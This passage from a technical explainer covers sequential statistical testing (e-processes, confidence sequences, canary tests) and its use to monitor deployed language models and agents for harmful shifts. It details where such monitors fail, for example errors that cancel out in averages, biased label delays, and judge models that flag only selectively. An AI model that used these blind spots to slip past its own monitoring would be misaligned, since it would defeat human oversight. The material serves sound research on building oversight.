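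$$E_n=\frac{\prod_{i=1}^{n}q_i(x_i)}{\max_{P\in\text{null}}P(x_1,\dots,x_n)},$$

where $q_i(x_i)$ is the probability that the gamblers gave to output $x_i$ before it appeared. Xu and colleagues describe this as the sequential form of universal inference, a general method that needs only the likelihood under each distribution. For the 1% limit and Ville's predictions, the e-process is above 20 at output 1,000 if there have been at least 25 violations. The earlier bet on a 5% rate needs 27.

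For the 1% limit, a single test supermartingale would have been enough. E-processes are needed when the null hypothesis is too broad for one. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas note that many interesting hypotheses have no useful test supermartingale but do have powerful e-processes. For example, a monitor can check whether violations have begun to cluster by testing the hypothesis that they occur independently at a constant but unknown rate. The numerator of the e-process uses the monitor's predictions, which can assign a higher probability to a violation shortly after another one. The denominator uses the constant rate that best fits the whole record.

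Many organisations prefer to report p-values. Ramesh Johari, Leo Pekelis and David Walsh defined an always-valid p-value in 2015 as one that falls to $a$ or below with probability at most $a$ under the null hypothesis, whenever the analyst stops. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, give the conversion from an e-process:

$$p_n=\frac{1}{\max_{s\le n}E_s}.$$

This p-value never rises. In the example with three violations, it reaches 0.049 at output 47 and stays there, no matter how many clean outputs follow.

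Sequential tests and confidence sequences can be converted into each other. If every possible value of a parameter has its own sequential test, the values not yet rejected form a confidence sequence. Conversely, a confidence sequence gives a test of any particular value, which rejects the value once it leaves the sequence. The betting games construct confidence sequences by inverting tests in the first way, and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas cite a proof that this method can reproduce or improve on any other construction.

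### A/B tests and software releases

Online companies needed these methods for A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen visitors and compares the results. The data arrive continuously on a dashboard, so people look often and stop the test when they like what they see.

In 2017, Johari and colleagues described how they had adapted the normal mixture for a commercial testing platform. Their method, a mixture sequential probability ratio test, averages Wald's likelihood ratio over many possible differences between the versions being compared. Howard and colleagues trace this test to Robbins's 1970 paper, *Statistical Methods Related to the Law of the Iterated Logarithm*. The test suited a product with many different customers because it doesn't need a planned sample size or a fixed stopping rule.

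The correction can change a conclusion. A difference of two standard errors has a p-value of 0.046 in a single planned test. At the sample size for which the mixture is tightest, the same difference gives a likelihood ratio of only about 2. If the ratio was never higher before, the always-valid p-value is about 0.5.

Howard and colleagues object that the platform's intervals rest on an asymptotic argument without a rigorous justification and resemble the strategy that failed for 1% events in the simulations. They also criticise the platform for reporting the overlap of all the intervals so far. This is valid if the true difference is constant, but if the difference drifts, the overlap can become empty. The platform then discards the old data and starts again. An experimenter who had a very precise but misleading estimate just before the reset now knows almost nothing, and may already have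 acted on that estimate.

Netflix uses sequential tests when it releases software. In a canary test, engineers give a new version to a small random group of users and compare it with a control group on the current version. If the groups are the same size and the versions equally reliable, each new error is equally likely to come from either group. This remains true when traffic rises in the evening, so the engineers do not need to know the normal error rate. Suppose a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the new version causes twice as many errors. Each error in the canary group multiplies the wealth by 4/3, and each error in the control group multiplies it by 2/3. If the bet is right, the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 53 errors. The calculation fails if one faulty device reports the same error repeatedly, because the next error is then more likely to come from that device's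 group.

Companies usually watch many metrics and report only the interesting ones, which adds another source of error. If an analyst reports only intervals that lie above zero, and nothing has improved, every reported interval is wrong. Xu and colleagues bound the expected share of reported intervals that miss their true values. To keep that expected share within 5% when reporting 2 out of 20 metrics, the analyst widens both intervals to a confidence level of $1-0.05\times 2/20=99.5\%$. For intervals built from e-values, including confidence sequences from the betting games, the bound holds regardless of how the metrics depend on one another or how the analyst chose them. An older procedure for general intervals would require about 99.86% under the same conditions. Xu and colleagues tried their method on A/B testing data from Twitter.

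### The cost compared with planned looks

The main objection to all these methods is that they detect fewer real effects than a group sequential design when looks are few and planned. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a clinical trial that compares success rates under two treatments, with 20 equally spaced looks and a false-positive limit of 2.5%. A group sequential boundary similar to O'Brien and Fleming's had 86.1% power, and an e-process had 72.3%. Both needed about 140 patients per treatment on average, so the e-process did not make up for its lower power by stopping earlier. Unadjusted repeated testing had a false-positive rate of 13% to 15%.

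The e-process loses power because its threshold controls false alarms over an endless trial with a look after every patient, whereas the simulated trial ends after the twentieth look. Some of the loss may also come from the choice of bets. Sokolova and Sokolov warn that an e-process designed for a much larger or smaller effect than the real one can have very low power.

They also report that the gap depends on the schedule and reverses under continuous monitoring. That result probably depends on the planned boundary used for comparison, because a planned boundary can also allow continuous looks up to a fixed end. Mathis and Waudby-Smith construct such boundaries, which they call confidence horizons. The analyst chooses the first and last looks, for example at 1,000 and 10,000 observations, and may look at any time in between. In the version that extends Pocock's design, the half-width is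 a constant number of standard errors. It is 1.96 if the first and last looks coincide, and about 2.8 for a tenfold range by a standard approximation. The normal mixture for $n=1{,}000$ needs between 3.0 and 3.2 over the same range. The gain is modest, and the guarantee is only asymptotic and ends at the last look.

Group sequential designs also have the advantage of being familiar to regulators. Sokolova and Sokolov recommend them for trials with standard outcomes and a fixed schedule, and recommend e-processes when looks are frequent or irregular or when the experiment may continue beyond its original plan. Their example is REMAP-CAP, an open-ended pneumonia trial that began to enrol COVID-19 patients within two days of the pandemic declaration and eventually included more than 24,000 patients. The trial's organisers could not have planned their looks at the data in advance, because the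 timing depended on the pandemic.

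## 2021–2026: monitoring the stream of outputs from a deployed model

A team with a fixed limit on a model's violation rate can monitor the model's outputs with a test martingale or a confidence sequence. Often, though, a team has no such limit and wants to know whether the model has become worse than it was in testing. It knows the earlier rate only from a finite set of labelled examples. The inputs also shift constantly as users and topics change. Most of these shifts are harmless, so an alarm at every one would be useless.

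### Comparing deployment with a measured baseline

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed a monitor for this situation. Each output has a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean output. The expected loss is the model's risk. Write $R_S$ for the risk under test conditions (the source) and $R_T$ for the risk in deployment (the target). The null hypothesis allows a tolerance $\varepsilon$ that the team chooses:

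$$R_T\le R_S+\varepsilon .$$

The team knows neither risk, so it bounds both:

- Before deployment, it computes an upper bound $U$ on $R_S$ from labelled examples, with error probability $\delta_S$. An ordinary confidence bound is enough, because the team computes it only once.
- During deployment, it updates a lower confidence sequence $L_t$ for $R_T$, with error probability $\delta_T$ over the whole run.
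- The alarm sounds at the first look at which $L_t>U+\varepsilon$.

If the null hypothesis is true and both bounds are correct, then $L_t\le R_T\le R_S+\varepsilon\le U+\varepsilon$, and the alarm does not go off. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to be wrong, which happens with probability at most $\delta_S+\delta_T$.

Suppose that testing found 10 violations in 1,000 outputs and that the team tolerates an increase of one percentage point. With a 5% false-alarm budget, split equally, $U$ is 1.8% and the alarm sounds when $L_t$ passes 2.8%. If the deployed model violates the rule in 5% of outputs from the start, a betting confidence sequence with Ville's predictions raises the alarm after roughly 1,100 outputs. With ten times as much testing and the same 1% rate, it would need about 560. If the limit were instead fixed in advance at 2%, there would be no baseline to estimate,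 and it would need about 400.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested whether harmless changes would set off the monitor. They trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits, fed it distorted ones, and set the tolerance at 10%. Of the three distortions, only moving the digit within the image consistently set off the alarm, although people would arguably find that distortion the easiest to read. In a similar test with photographs and three densities of artificial fog, only the densest fog was consistently harmful.

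### When the risk drifts

A deployed model's risk can change over time. For this case, Podkopaev and Ramdas define $R_T$ at look $t$ as the average risk of all outputs up to $t$ and track it with an empirical Bernstein confidence sequence.

This average responds slowly to a late failure. If a model has 1% violations for 1,000 outputs and 5% afterwards, the average passes 2%, the true baseline plus the tolerance, only after another 333 outputs. Until then the null hypothesis is still true, so an alarm would count as false even though the model has already failed. The average takes more than 800 outputs after the change to pass the 2.8% that the alarm requires, and the lower bound takes even longer.

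Podkopaev and Ramdas mention that a team can instead start a new test at every look, as an e-detector does, and accept a guaranteed minimum average run length rather than a bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, also treat a harmful shift as a changepoint. Their method's expected detection delay is inversely related to the increase in risk, so it detects larger increases sooner on average.

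### Conformal test martingales

In 2021, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues proposed retraining a model when its data stop being exchangeable. Data are exchangeable if every ordering of the same observations is equally probable, as with independent draws from one distribution. They test for exchangeability with a conformal test martingale, which does not require a baseline rate.

It begins with a conformity score $s_n$ for each example, with low scores for strange ones. The score can measure how far a prediction was from the truth, or it can be a monitor's suspicion score with the sign reversed, which requires no labels. The software then ranks the newest score among all the scores so far and turns the rank into a p-value,

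$$p_n=\frac{\#\{i\le n: s_i<s_n\}+u\,\#\{i\le n: s_i=s_n\}}{n},$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the data are exchangeable, the newest score is equally likely to have any rank. The p-values are then independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

A gambler can bet against that uniform distribution. One simple bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by $1/(2\sqrt{p_n})$, which has an average of 1 for a uniform p-value. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value near 1 roughly halves it. By Ville's inequality, an alarm set to sound when the wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding while the data are exchangeable.

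The null hypothesis is that the outputs are exchangeable, so the method tests for change rather than harm. If the model violates the rule in 5% of outputs from the first day, the data are exchangeable and the wealth has no tendency to grow. A lasting change can also become harder to detect as the record fills with outputs produced after it. After 1,000 outputs with 10 violations, the next violation has a p-value of at most 1.1%. If the rate then rises to 5%, the record after another 1,000 outputs contains about 60 violations in 2,000, and a further violation can have a p-value of up to 3%. As this continues, the bets gain less and less, and the wealth can eventually fall.

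Podkopaev and Ramdas found both problems in simulations of a classifier whose accuracy depends on how common each class is. When a harmful change was present from the start, the martingales did not grow. When 100 normal examples came first, only a small fraction of 50 runs detected a fall in accuracy of more than 10%. Under slow drift, the wealth behaved much the same whether the drift was harmful or benign. The comparison somewhat favours their method, which had 1,000 labelled source examples to estimate its baseline. A team could also give the martingale those examples by placing them at the start of the stream.

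A longer history would not stop alarms about harmless changes. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) changed a system's scores in three ways without changing any of its errors. A conformal test martingale raised an alarm in 14%, 96% and 97% of runs, while a monitor of the errors themselves did so in 0.3%. The scores had changed, so rejecting the martingale's null hypothesis was correct, but these were false alarms for a team that wants to know about errors.

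### Allowing for an expected change

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, generalise the martingale by giving the examples unequal weights. The p-value becomes

$$p_n=\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i<s_n}w_i+u\sum_{i:\,s_i=s_n}w_i}{\sum_{i\le n}w_i}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is proportional to the chance that example $i$, out of all those seen so far, would be the newest one. Under exchangeability all the weights are equal, which gives the ordinary p-value.

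Suppose medical questions rise from 10% to 30% of the traffic. For the first output after the change, an earlier medical example has weight $0.30/0.10=3$ and any other example has weight $0.70/0.90\approx0.78$. If the model answers each kind of question as before, the p-values are again uniform and the shift in traffic does not change the wealth on average. The wealth can still grow if the model's medical answers become stranger than before.

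The null hypothesis is therefore that the stream has changed only in the way the weights describe. If the team has to estimate the weights, a poor estimate can also set off the alarm. Even with correct weights, the monitor can miss harm. If the model has always made more errors on medical questions, its overall error rate rises when those questions make up more of the traffic, but the null hypothesis remains true.

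| Monitor | Null hypothesis | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bet against a fixed limit | Given the past, the violation rate never exceeds the limit | Labels |
| Risk tracking | The average risk so far never exceeds the source risk plus the tolerance | Labels from before and during deployment |
| Conformal test martingale | The data are exchangeable | A score for each example |
| Weighted version | The data changed only as the weights describe | A score and a weight for each example |

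### Why an average guarantee does not make a fair bet

Conformal methods also offer an error guarantee. Dubey and Huo show why this guarantee is not a ready-made null hypothesis for a betting monitor, although it looks like one. They study a question-answering service that retrieves documents and returns a set of possible answers, where a miss occurs if the set does not contain the right answer.

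Conformal prediction sets the service's threshold from labelled questions. The team scores how badly the right answer fits each question. With 100 questions and a target miss rate of 10%, it uses the 91st smallest score as the threshold. The service then returns every candidate answer that scores no higher. For a new question, it omits the right answer with probability $10/101$, or 9.9%, which meets the target.

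It seems natural to bet against a miss rate of 10%. If $M_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the wealth multiplies at each question by

$$1+\lambda_t\,(M_t-0.10),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet. But the 9.9% is an average over all the sets of 100 questions that the team might have drawn. The team drew one set, and the threshold from that set has its own miss rate for the whole deployment. For continuous scores, this rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 91, which has a mean of 9.9% and a standard deviation of 3.0%.

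In 45% of draws the miss rate is above 10%, so every bet favours the gambler, and a gambler who bets well is certain to reach 20 dollars eventually. About 45% of these services would therefore raise an alarm in an endless run, even though the team followed the procedure correctly and nothing has changed since. In about one draw in seven the miss rate is above 13%, and at 13% the best bet typically reaches 20 dollars after only about 650 questions.

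The bets are unfair from the second question on. The first question has a 9.9% chance of a miss. If it is a miss, the team has probably drawn a lenient-looking set of questions that made the threshold too strict, and the chance of a miss on the second question rises to $11/102$, or 10.8%. As with the model that violated the rule only on certain topics, the bets are fair only on average, so Ville's inequality does not apply.

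Dubey and Huo replace the target with an upper bound on the miss rate of the threshold actually in use, calculated as a high quantile of the beta distribution. With 100 labelled questions and a 1.25% chance that the bound is wrong, the gambler bets against 17.5% instead of 10%. The total false-alarm probability is at most the chance of a wrong bound plus the chance allowed by Ville's inequality. The drawback is that the service's miss rate can drift from 10% to 17% without giving the gambler any advantage. More labelled questions narrow this gap, and with 1,000 the bound is about 12%.

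### Replacing the model

Developers often change a deployed system, and a bound for one model does not apply to its replacement. If each new bound has a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong grows with the number of changes, just as the chance of a false alarm grows with repeated checks. Dubey and Huo track one gambler's wealth across all the changes and divide a fixed total error probability among the bounds. The overall false-alarm probability then stays within that total, however many changes the team makes and for whatever reasons.

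The guarantee depends on the order of events. The team must choose the new model before drawing the questions that calibrate it, and must fix the threshold, the bound and the bet before each question arrives. When Dubey and Huo simulated setting the bound after seeing the outcome, the false-alarm rate was 15% instead of the permitted 5%. Every attempt at calibration also uses up part of the budget, even if the team discards the result.

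They tested the monitor on stored scores from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, which rated the ten answer options of questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. After 500 questions, each simulated deployment switched to a single subject. A separate audit classed a switch as harmful if it pushed the miss rate above the bound. With a 5% budget, all 210 harmful runs raised an alarm within 5,000 questions. There were no alarms in the 192 benign runs, the 30 runs without a switch, or the 18 runs that the audit could not classify. The switches were abrupt and the multiple-choice questions had immediate labels, which are favourable conditions for any monitor.

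In another experiment, a weaker model with 0.5 billion parameters replaced the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The miss rate rose to 15.4% with the old model's threshold, but was 8.9% with a threshold set using fresh questions, below the 10% target.

A team that only wants to compare two versions can use a paired form of Netflix's canary test, which doesn't require estimating a baseline. The test gives both versions the same prompts and bets only on those where exactly one version violates the rule. Suppose it multiplies its wealth by 1.5 when only the new version violates the rule and by 0.5 when only the old one does. If the old version's violation rate is 1%, the new one's is 3%, and violations are independent between versions, the wealth reaches 20 after about 22 bets, or about 560 prompts.

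This test allows no increase in the violation rate, so with suitable bets it would eventually reject an update that raised the rate from 1% to 1.01%. To allow a small increase, the team can subtract the permitted amount from the difference between the two versions' losses and bet on the result, but prompts on which the versions agree then also affect the test.

### A certificate for every round of one deployment

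A monitor can also use its wealth to decide when a model may answer. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) consider a hospital that updates its own medical language model every week. A contract requires that at most 5% of released answers fail an automatic check of dosages and guidelines. This limit applies to this hospital at every moment, so meeting it only on average across many hospitals or over the long run would not satisfy the contract.

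The model attaches a confidence score to each answer, and the hospital releases answers that score high enough. Khosravi and Huo consider 15 possible cut-offs. For each one, a gambler bets against the null hypothesis that the cut-off is unsafe, so growing wealth is evidence of safety. When an answer clears the cut-off, the gambler's wealth rises if the answer passes the check and falls if it fails. The hospital uses the most permissive cut-off whose gambler has accumulated enough wealth, and releases nothing if there is none. Ville's inequality now bounds the probability of approving an unsafe cut-off.

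With 15 cut-offs and an error budget of 5%, a gambler needs a wealth of about 490. The paper's formula makes very small bets when the limit is low. At a 5% limit, each passing answer multiplies the wealth by only 1.0028, so the hospital needs about 2,240 answers before it may release the first one, even if every answer passes. With the largest bet the method permits, it would need 239 answers. At a 20% limit, it needs only about 100 with the paper's formula.

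The guarantee is also weaker than the contract. With high probability, the share of failures among released answers never exceeds 5% plus a term of order $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of answers released so far. Ignoring constants, which the theorem does not specify, that term is 10 percentage points after 100 answers and 1 point after 10,000. The proof also assumes that less confident answers fail at least as often as more confident ones, even as the model changes, and that the safe cut-off drifts at a limited rate.

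Khosravi and Huo ran the method on 480 simulated deployments from eight benchmarks, on 160 with deliberately unfavourable orderings, and on five live deployments in which the model kept learning. Of the ten methods they compared, only theirs both kept its guarantee and released answers in every setting. The method is useful only if the check's verdict arrives after the decision to release, because a hospital that had the verdict earlier could withhold the answers that failed.

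### Failures that cancel out in an average

Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, use a confidence sequence to measure how well a mathematical model fits the system it describes. They call this fit "alignment", a term that here does not refer to the values of an AI system. At each step, the model predicts the probabilities of the system's next state. Once that state is known, the monitor scores the prediction and updates its interval for the average expected score. They tested the monitor on Markov chains rather than language models. A variant that compares two models often identified the better predictor after a few hundred observations.

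Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, point out that such a monitor can miss a systematic error. In their example, an agent moves left or right along a line, and the model gives each intended move about a 75% chance of success. After a wind starts to blow, moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%. If the agent moves equally often in both directions, it still succeeds 75% of the time, and the model's average prediction score stays the same. A gambler who takes the direction into account can make money on moves in both directions.

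The same cancellation can occur in a language model. An update might raise the violation rate on medical questions from 1% to 2% and lower it on equally common legal questions from 1% to zero. The overall rate stays at 1%, so risk tracking raises no alarm. A team that cares about each topic can split the gambler's dollar among the topics, bet on each separately, and raise the alarm when the combined wealth reaches $20. This keeps the false-alarm bound at 5%. With two topics, it delays an alarm only by the time one bet takes to double its money.

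### Labels that arrive late

Risk tracking and bets on violations need a label for each output, and labeling can take weeks. A bet can wait for its label, so delay alone does not affect the false-alarm guarantee, but the guarantee fails if the delay depends on the outcome. Suppose users complain about violations within a day, while reviewers confirm clean outputs only after a month. Almost every label that arrives in the first month is a violation, even if the true rate is 1%. The monitor that bets on 5% against 1% then raises a false alarm after the second complaint.

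A safe remedy is to settle the bets in the order of the outputs, whatever order the labels arrive in, but one slow label then delays all the later bets. Dubey and Huo prove that a team may use labels as they arrive if the delays are independent of the misses, the system stays the same, and the team fixes the bet before each batch of labels. In simulations of seven such delay patterns, the false-alarm rate was between 1.9% and 2.2%, within the 5% budget. If the team decides beforehand not to label an output, it places no bet on that output.

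Until the labels arrive, a team can only watch other signals. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested such signals on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial changes and simulated waits of 30 to 180 days for the fraud labels. A combination of signals detected every change that affected the inputs, but none that affected only the inputs' relation to fraud. No method can detect that kind of change from inputs alone. The equivalent for a language model is a stream of ordinary questions whose right answers have changed.

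### Labels from another model

A second language model can judge every output immediately, but its mistakes can look like changes in the model it judges. Suppose the judge catches 90% of violations and flags 2% of clean outputs. At a true violation rate of 1%, it flags 2.9% of all outputs. If a new topic causes the judge to flag 4% of clean outputs, the total rises to 4.9%, even though the true violation rate is still 1%.

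Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, correct the judge with a few true labels. At each look, the team has a small labelled sample and a larger unlabelled one. It estimates the risk as

$$\hat R=\eta\,\bar J_{\text{unlabelled}}+\bar Y_{\text{labelled}}-\eta\,\bar J_{\text{labelled}},$$

where $\bar J$ is the average loss according to the judge, $\bar Y$ is the average loss according to the true labels, and $\eta$ sets how much to rely on the judge. Both samples come from the same stream, so the two judge terms cancel on average however wrong the judge is. The estimate therefore has the right mean for every $\eta$, provided that the team chooses $\eta$ from earlier data only. It can go into the same comparison between a lower confidence sequence and an upper bound that Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced.

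A better judge makes the estimate less noisy but does not change its bias. With one labelled and 15 unlabelled outputs per look, the best choice of $\eta$ reduces the variance of the estimate by about 60% if the judge's losses have a correlation of 0.8 with the true ones, and by about 23% if the correlation is 0.5. The gain in speed is smaller than these figures suggest, because a single estimate can now lie between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$, and the confidence sequence has to allow for that wider range.

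Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answered questions from several benchmarks. At look 200 they began to add questions that it could not answer, and the average risk passed the permitted level at look 280. The alarm came at about look 530 with true labels alone, about look 509 with a weak judge, and about look 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest judge tested. The false-alarm rate in runs without a harmful change stayed below its target throughout. But the targets were lenient, at 15% for that check and 25% by default in the other experiments, and a stricter target would delay every alarm.

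The correction also requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the stream. If the team sends only flagged outputs to human reviewers, the labelled sample contains all the judge's wrong flags and none of the violations it missed. The two judge terms then don't cancel, and the false-alarm guarantee no longer holds.

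## December 2025–August 2026: alarms during an agent's run

An agent's run may last five steps or a hundred, and the label recording whether its final output is right arrives only at the end. Until then, a monitor has only the scores of a verifier, a model that reads the run so far and rates the agent's chance of success, so it cannot bet on labelled violations step by step. But runs are short and plentiful, so a developer can let the agent attempt a few hundred tasks, label the results, and see how the scores behave when nothing is wrong. Several monitors published since December 2025 use such labelled runs in place of a known null distribution.

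### A likelihood ratio learned from finished runs

E-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues first released in December 2025, turns the scores of any verifier into a statistic like the gambler's wealth. Let $S_1,\dots,S_t$ be the scores up to step $t$. Write $p_1$ for their probability density in successful runs and $p_0$ for their density in unsuccessful ones. The statistic is

$$M_t=\frac{p_0(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_1(S_1,\dots,S_t)} .$$

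With the true densities, this is a likelihood ratio and therefore a test martingale. But developers do not know the densities of whole sequences of scores. Bayes' rule replaces them with something easier to learn, the chance of success given the scores:

$$M_t=\frac{P(\text{failure}\mid S_1,\dots,S_t)}{P(\text{success}\mid S_1,\dots,S_t)}\cdot\frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})} .$$

For each step, Sadhuka and colleagues train a separate classifier, usually a simple logistic regression, that predicts success from the scores so far. Suppose 80% of all runs succeed, and after three steps the classifier estimates a 60% chance that this run will succeed. The statistic is then $(0.4/0.6)\times(0.8/0.2)\approx2.7$, so these scores are 2.7 times as probable in an unsuccessful run as in a successful one. The second factor adjusts for the 80% success rate, because a 60% chance is low for an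 agent that usually succeeds.

The classifier for step $t$ is trained only on runs that lasted at least $t$ steps. If failing runs tend to be longer, the statistic rises simply because a run has reached step $t$. Very long runs are rare, so the software keeps using the last classifier after the final step at which the data include both successes and failures.

### Why an alarm at 1/a fails

If the true densities were known, raising an alarm when $M_t\ge 1/a$ would keep the false-alarm rate per run at or below $a$, by Ville's inequality. This guarantee doesn't carry over to an estimated density ratio, because $M_t$ may then increase in expectation even during successful runs.

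For example, suppose the verifier gives a low score at 10% of the steps in successful runs and 40% of the steps in unsuccessful runs, independently at each step. A low score multiplies the wealth by 4 and any other score multiplies it by 0.67, so the average multiplier in successful runs is 1. In runs of ten steps, an alarm that goes off when the wealth reaches 20 flags 1.8% of successful runs. Now suppose the labelled runs contain too few low scores by chance, and the developer estimates 5% instead of 10%. A low score now multiplies the wealth by 8, the average multiplier in successful runs is 1.37, and the expected wealth after ten steps is about 23 instead of 1. The alarm flags 9.6% of successful runs, almost twice the permitted 5%.

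Using a separate classifier for each step adds another source of error. A martingale requires the estimate at step 5 to agree, on average, with the estimate at step 4, but separate classifiers don't guarantee this.

### The highest value in each run

Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold from data. They set aside part of the labelled runs, compute the statistic at every step of each successful run, and record the run's highest value. A run raises an alarm exactly when its highest value crosses the threshold, so a threshold above the highest values of 95% of successful runs meets a 5% false-alarm budget. This holds however many times the monitor checks and however the checks depend on one another, so the statistic doesn't have to be a martingale.

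The same argument works for any score. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for language-model agents, sets two thresholds from the maximum score of each safe run, one for holding an action and a stricter one for blocking it.

Calibrating each step separately takes far more data than calibrating on each run's maximum score. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares three rules for image generators. A threshold calibrated at one fixed step limits false alarms only at that step. Dividing the false-alarm budget among the steps covers the whole run, but with 50 steps and a 5% budget, each step may flag only 0.1% of safe runs, and a team needs at least 999 safe runs to find a threshold that strict. Calibrating on the maximum score needs at least 19 safe runs for the same 5% budget, however many steps there are.

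A threshold can also vary from step to step. If scores normally rise towards the end of a run, a constant threshold will produce most of its false alarms there. *Foresight* (2026), a monitor for robots, subtracts the average score of successful runs at the same step, divides by the usual spread, and takes the largest deviation in each run. An exact guarantee requires calculating the averages and spreads from different runs than the threshold, because the runs used to calculate them deviate less from those averages than new runs do. *Dream2Discern* (2026) uses the same runs for both, so it calls its 5% a nominal setting, not a guarantee.

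### Why 5% takes at least 59 successful runs

The maxima in a calibration set are only a sample, so the threshold might be too low by bad luck. Sadhuka and colleagues limit the chance of this to a chosen $\delta$. Sort the maxima of the $n$ successful runs as $M_{(1)}\le\dots\le M_{(n)}$, and let $q$ be the ideal threshold, which successful runs exceed with probability $a$. If the developer picks $M_{(k)}$, it is too low only if at least $k$ of the $n$ maxima fall below $q$. Each does so with probability at most $1-a$, so

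$$P(M_{(k)}<q)\le P\big(\text{Bin}(n,1-a)\ge k\big),$$

where $\text{Bin}(n,1-a)$ is the number of successes in $n$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $1-a$. The rule is to use the smallest $k$ for which the right side is at most $\delta$.

The most cautious choice is $k=n$, the highest maximum of all. It is too low only if all $n$ maxima fall below $q$, which has a probability of up to $(1-a)^n$. If that is still greater than $\delta$, no recorded value is high enough, and the software sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm. A usable threshold therefore requires

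$$(1-a)^n\le\delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-a)} .$$

For a 5% budget at 95% confidence, this is $2.996/0.0513=58.4$, so the developer needs 59 successful runs. With 58, the chance of setting the threshold too low could still be 5.1%.

Only successful runs count towards the 59, and Sadhuka and colleagues use half of their labelled runs to train the classifiers. If the agent succeeds half the time, the developer has to label about 240 runs. A developer who wants a single 5% limit that includes the risk of a bad calibration set can choose $a$ and $\delta$ so that they add up to 5%. For this limit, the E-valuator experiments set $a$ to 4.5% and $\delta$ to 0.5%, which raises the minimum to 116 successful runs.

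Thresholds of this kind predate language models. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work on Neyman–Pearson classification, which trains classifiers under a strict limit on one type of error.

### E-valuator on HotpotQA

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator with three agents on six datasets of mathematics problems and general questions. They calibrated it on 20% of the runs, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for 50 random splits. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, Claude Haiku 3.5 was the verifier and gave a probability of success after each tool call. The results for a budget of 40% were as follows:

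| Method | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Raw verifier, alarm below a 40% chance of success | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Randomized Ville | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Verifier's score with a calibrated threshold | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Randomized Ville applies the threshold $1/a$ to the same estimated ratio. At the last step, it multiplies the threshold by a random number between 0 and 1, and the lower threshold permits more alarms. The method would be valid if the ratio were an exact martingale. It exceeded the budget only slightly on this dataset, but it also failed on three of the others.

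The raw verifier raised 50% more false alarms than the budget allowed. Even accurate probabilities do not limit false alarms. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, the verifier correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. An alarm set to go off below 1% then flags every run in the larger group, which produces about half of all successful runs.

The last row of the table applies E-valuator's threshold rule directly to the verifier's score. Sadhuka and colleagues take this method's low power as evidence that the likelihood ratio is essential. The comparison is less clear, though, because the method used less than a third of its false-alarm budget, so the table compares two methods at very different false-alarm rates. A likely reason is that Haiku writes its probabilities as text and probably favours round numbers. If a large group of successful runs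 shares the same lowest score, any threshold flags either the whole group or none of it. Rounding can't fully explain E-valuator's advantage, since E-valuator also had more power on MATH, a set of competition problems where the verifier gives a continuous score.

On MATH with a 30% budget, E-valuator stopped unsuccessful runs after an average of 5.5 steps, while every competing method averaged at least 6.8. In another comparison on the same dataset, it kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. The other methods needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach similar accuracy.

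### One threshold on the raw score

In July 2026, Schirmer and colleagues questioned whether a monitor needs the likelihood ratio. Their alarm sounds the first time the verifier's score falls below a single threshold $\lambda$, which they choose in one of two ways.

Conformal risk control limits the false-alarm rate on average over possible calibration sets. Let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the share of the $n$ successful calibration runs that the monitor would flag. The rule picks

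$$\hat\lambda=\max\Big\{\lambda:\ \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le a\Big\}.$$

The number of flagged runs plus one, divided by $n+1$, must not exceed $a$. The added one counts the next run as a false alarm in advance. The reason is the same as for conformal p-values. If all the runs come from the same source, the new run's lowest score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$, and the rule limits the share of ranks that raise an alarm to $a$.

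The alternative is an upper confidence bound $U(\lambda)$, which is at least as high as the true false-alarm rate with probability $1-\delta$. The rule picks

$$\hat\lambda=\max\{\lambda:\ U(\lambda)\le a\},$$

so the chosen threshold meets the budget in all but a share $\delta$ of calibration sets. Schirmer and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which works for any loss between 0 and 1. An alarm either sounds or does not, so an exact binomial bound would also work, and it would lead to the same choice as E-valuator's threshold rule.

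The table shows how much the two kinds of guarantee differ for a 5% budget. It gives the threshold's rank among the calibration runs, with the most suspicious run ranked first, assuming no tied scores.

| Successful runs | Conformal risk control | Binomial rule at 95% confidence | Average false-alarm rate of the binomial rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1st | no threshold | – |
| 59 | 3rd | 1st | 1.7% |
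| 100 | 5th | 2nd | 2.0% |
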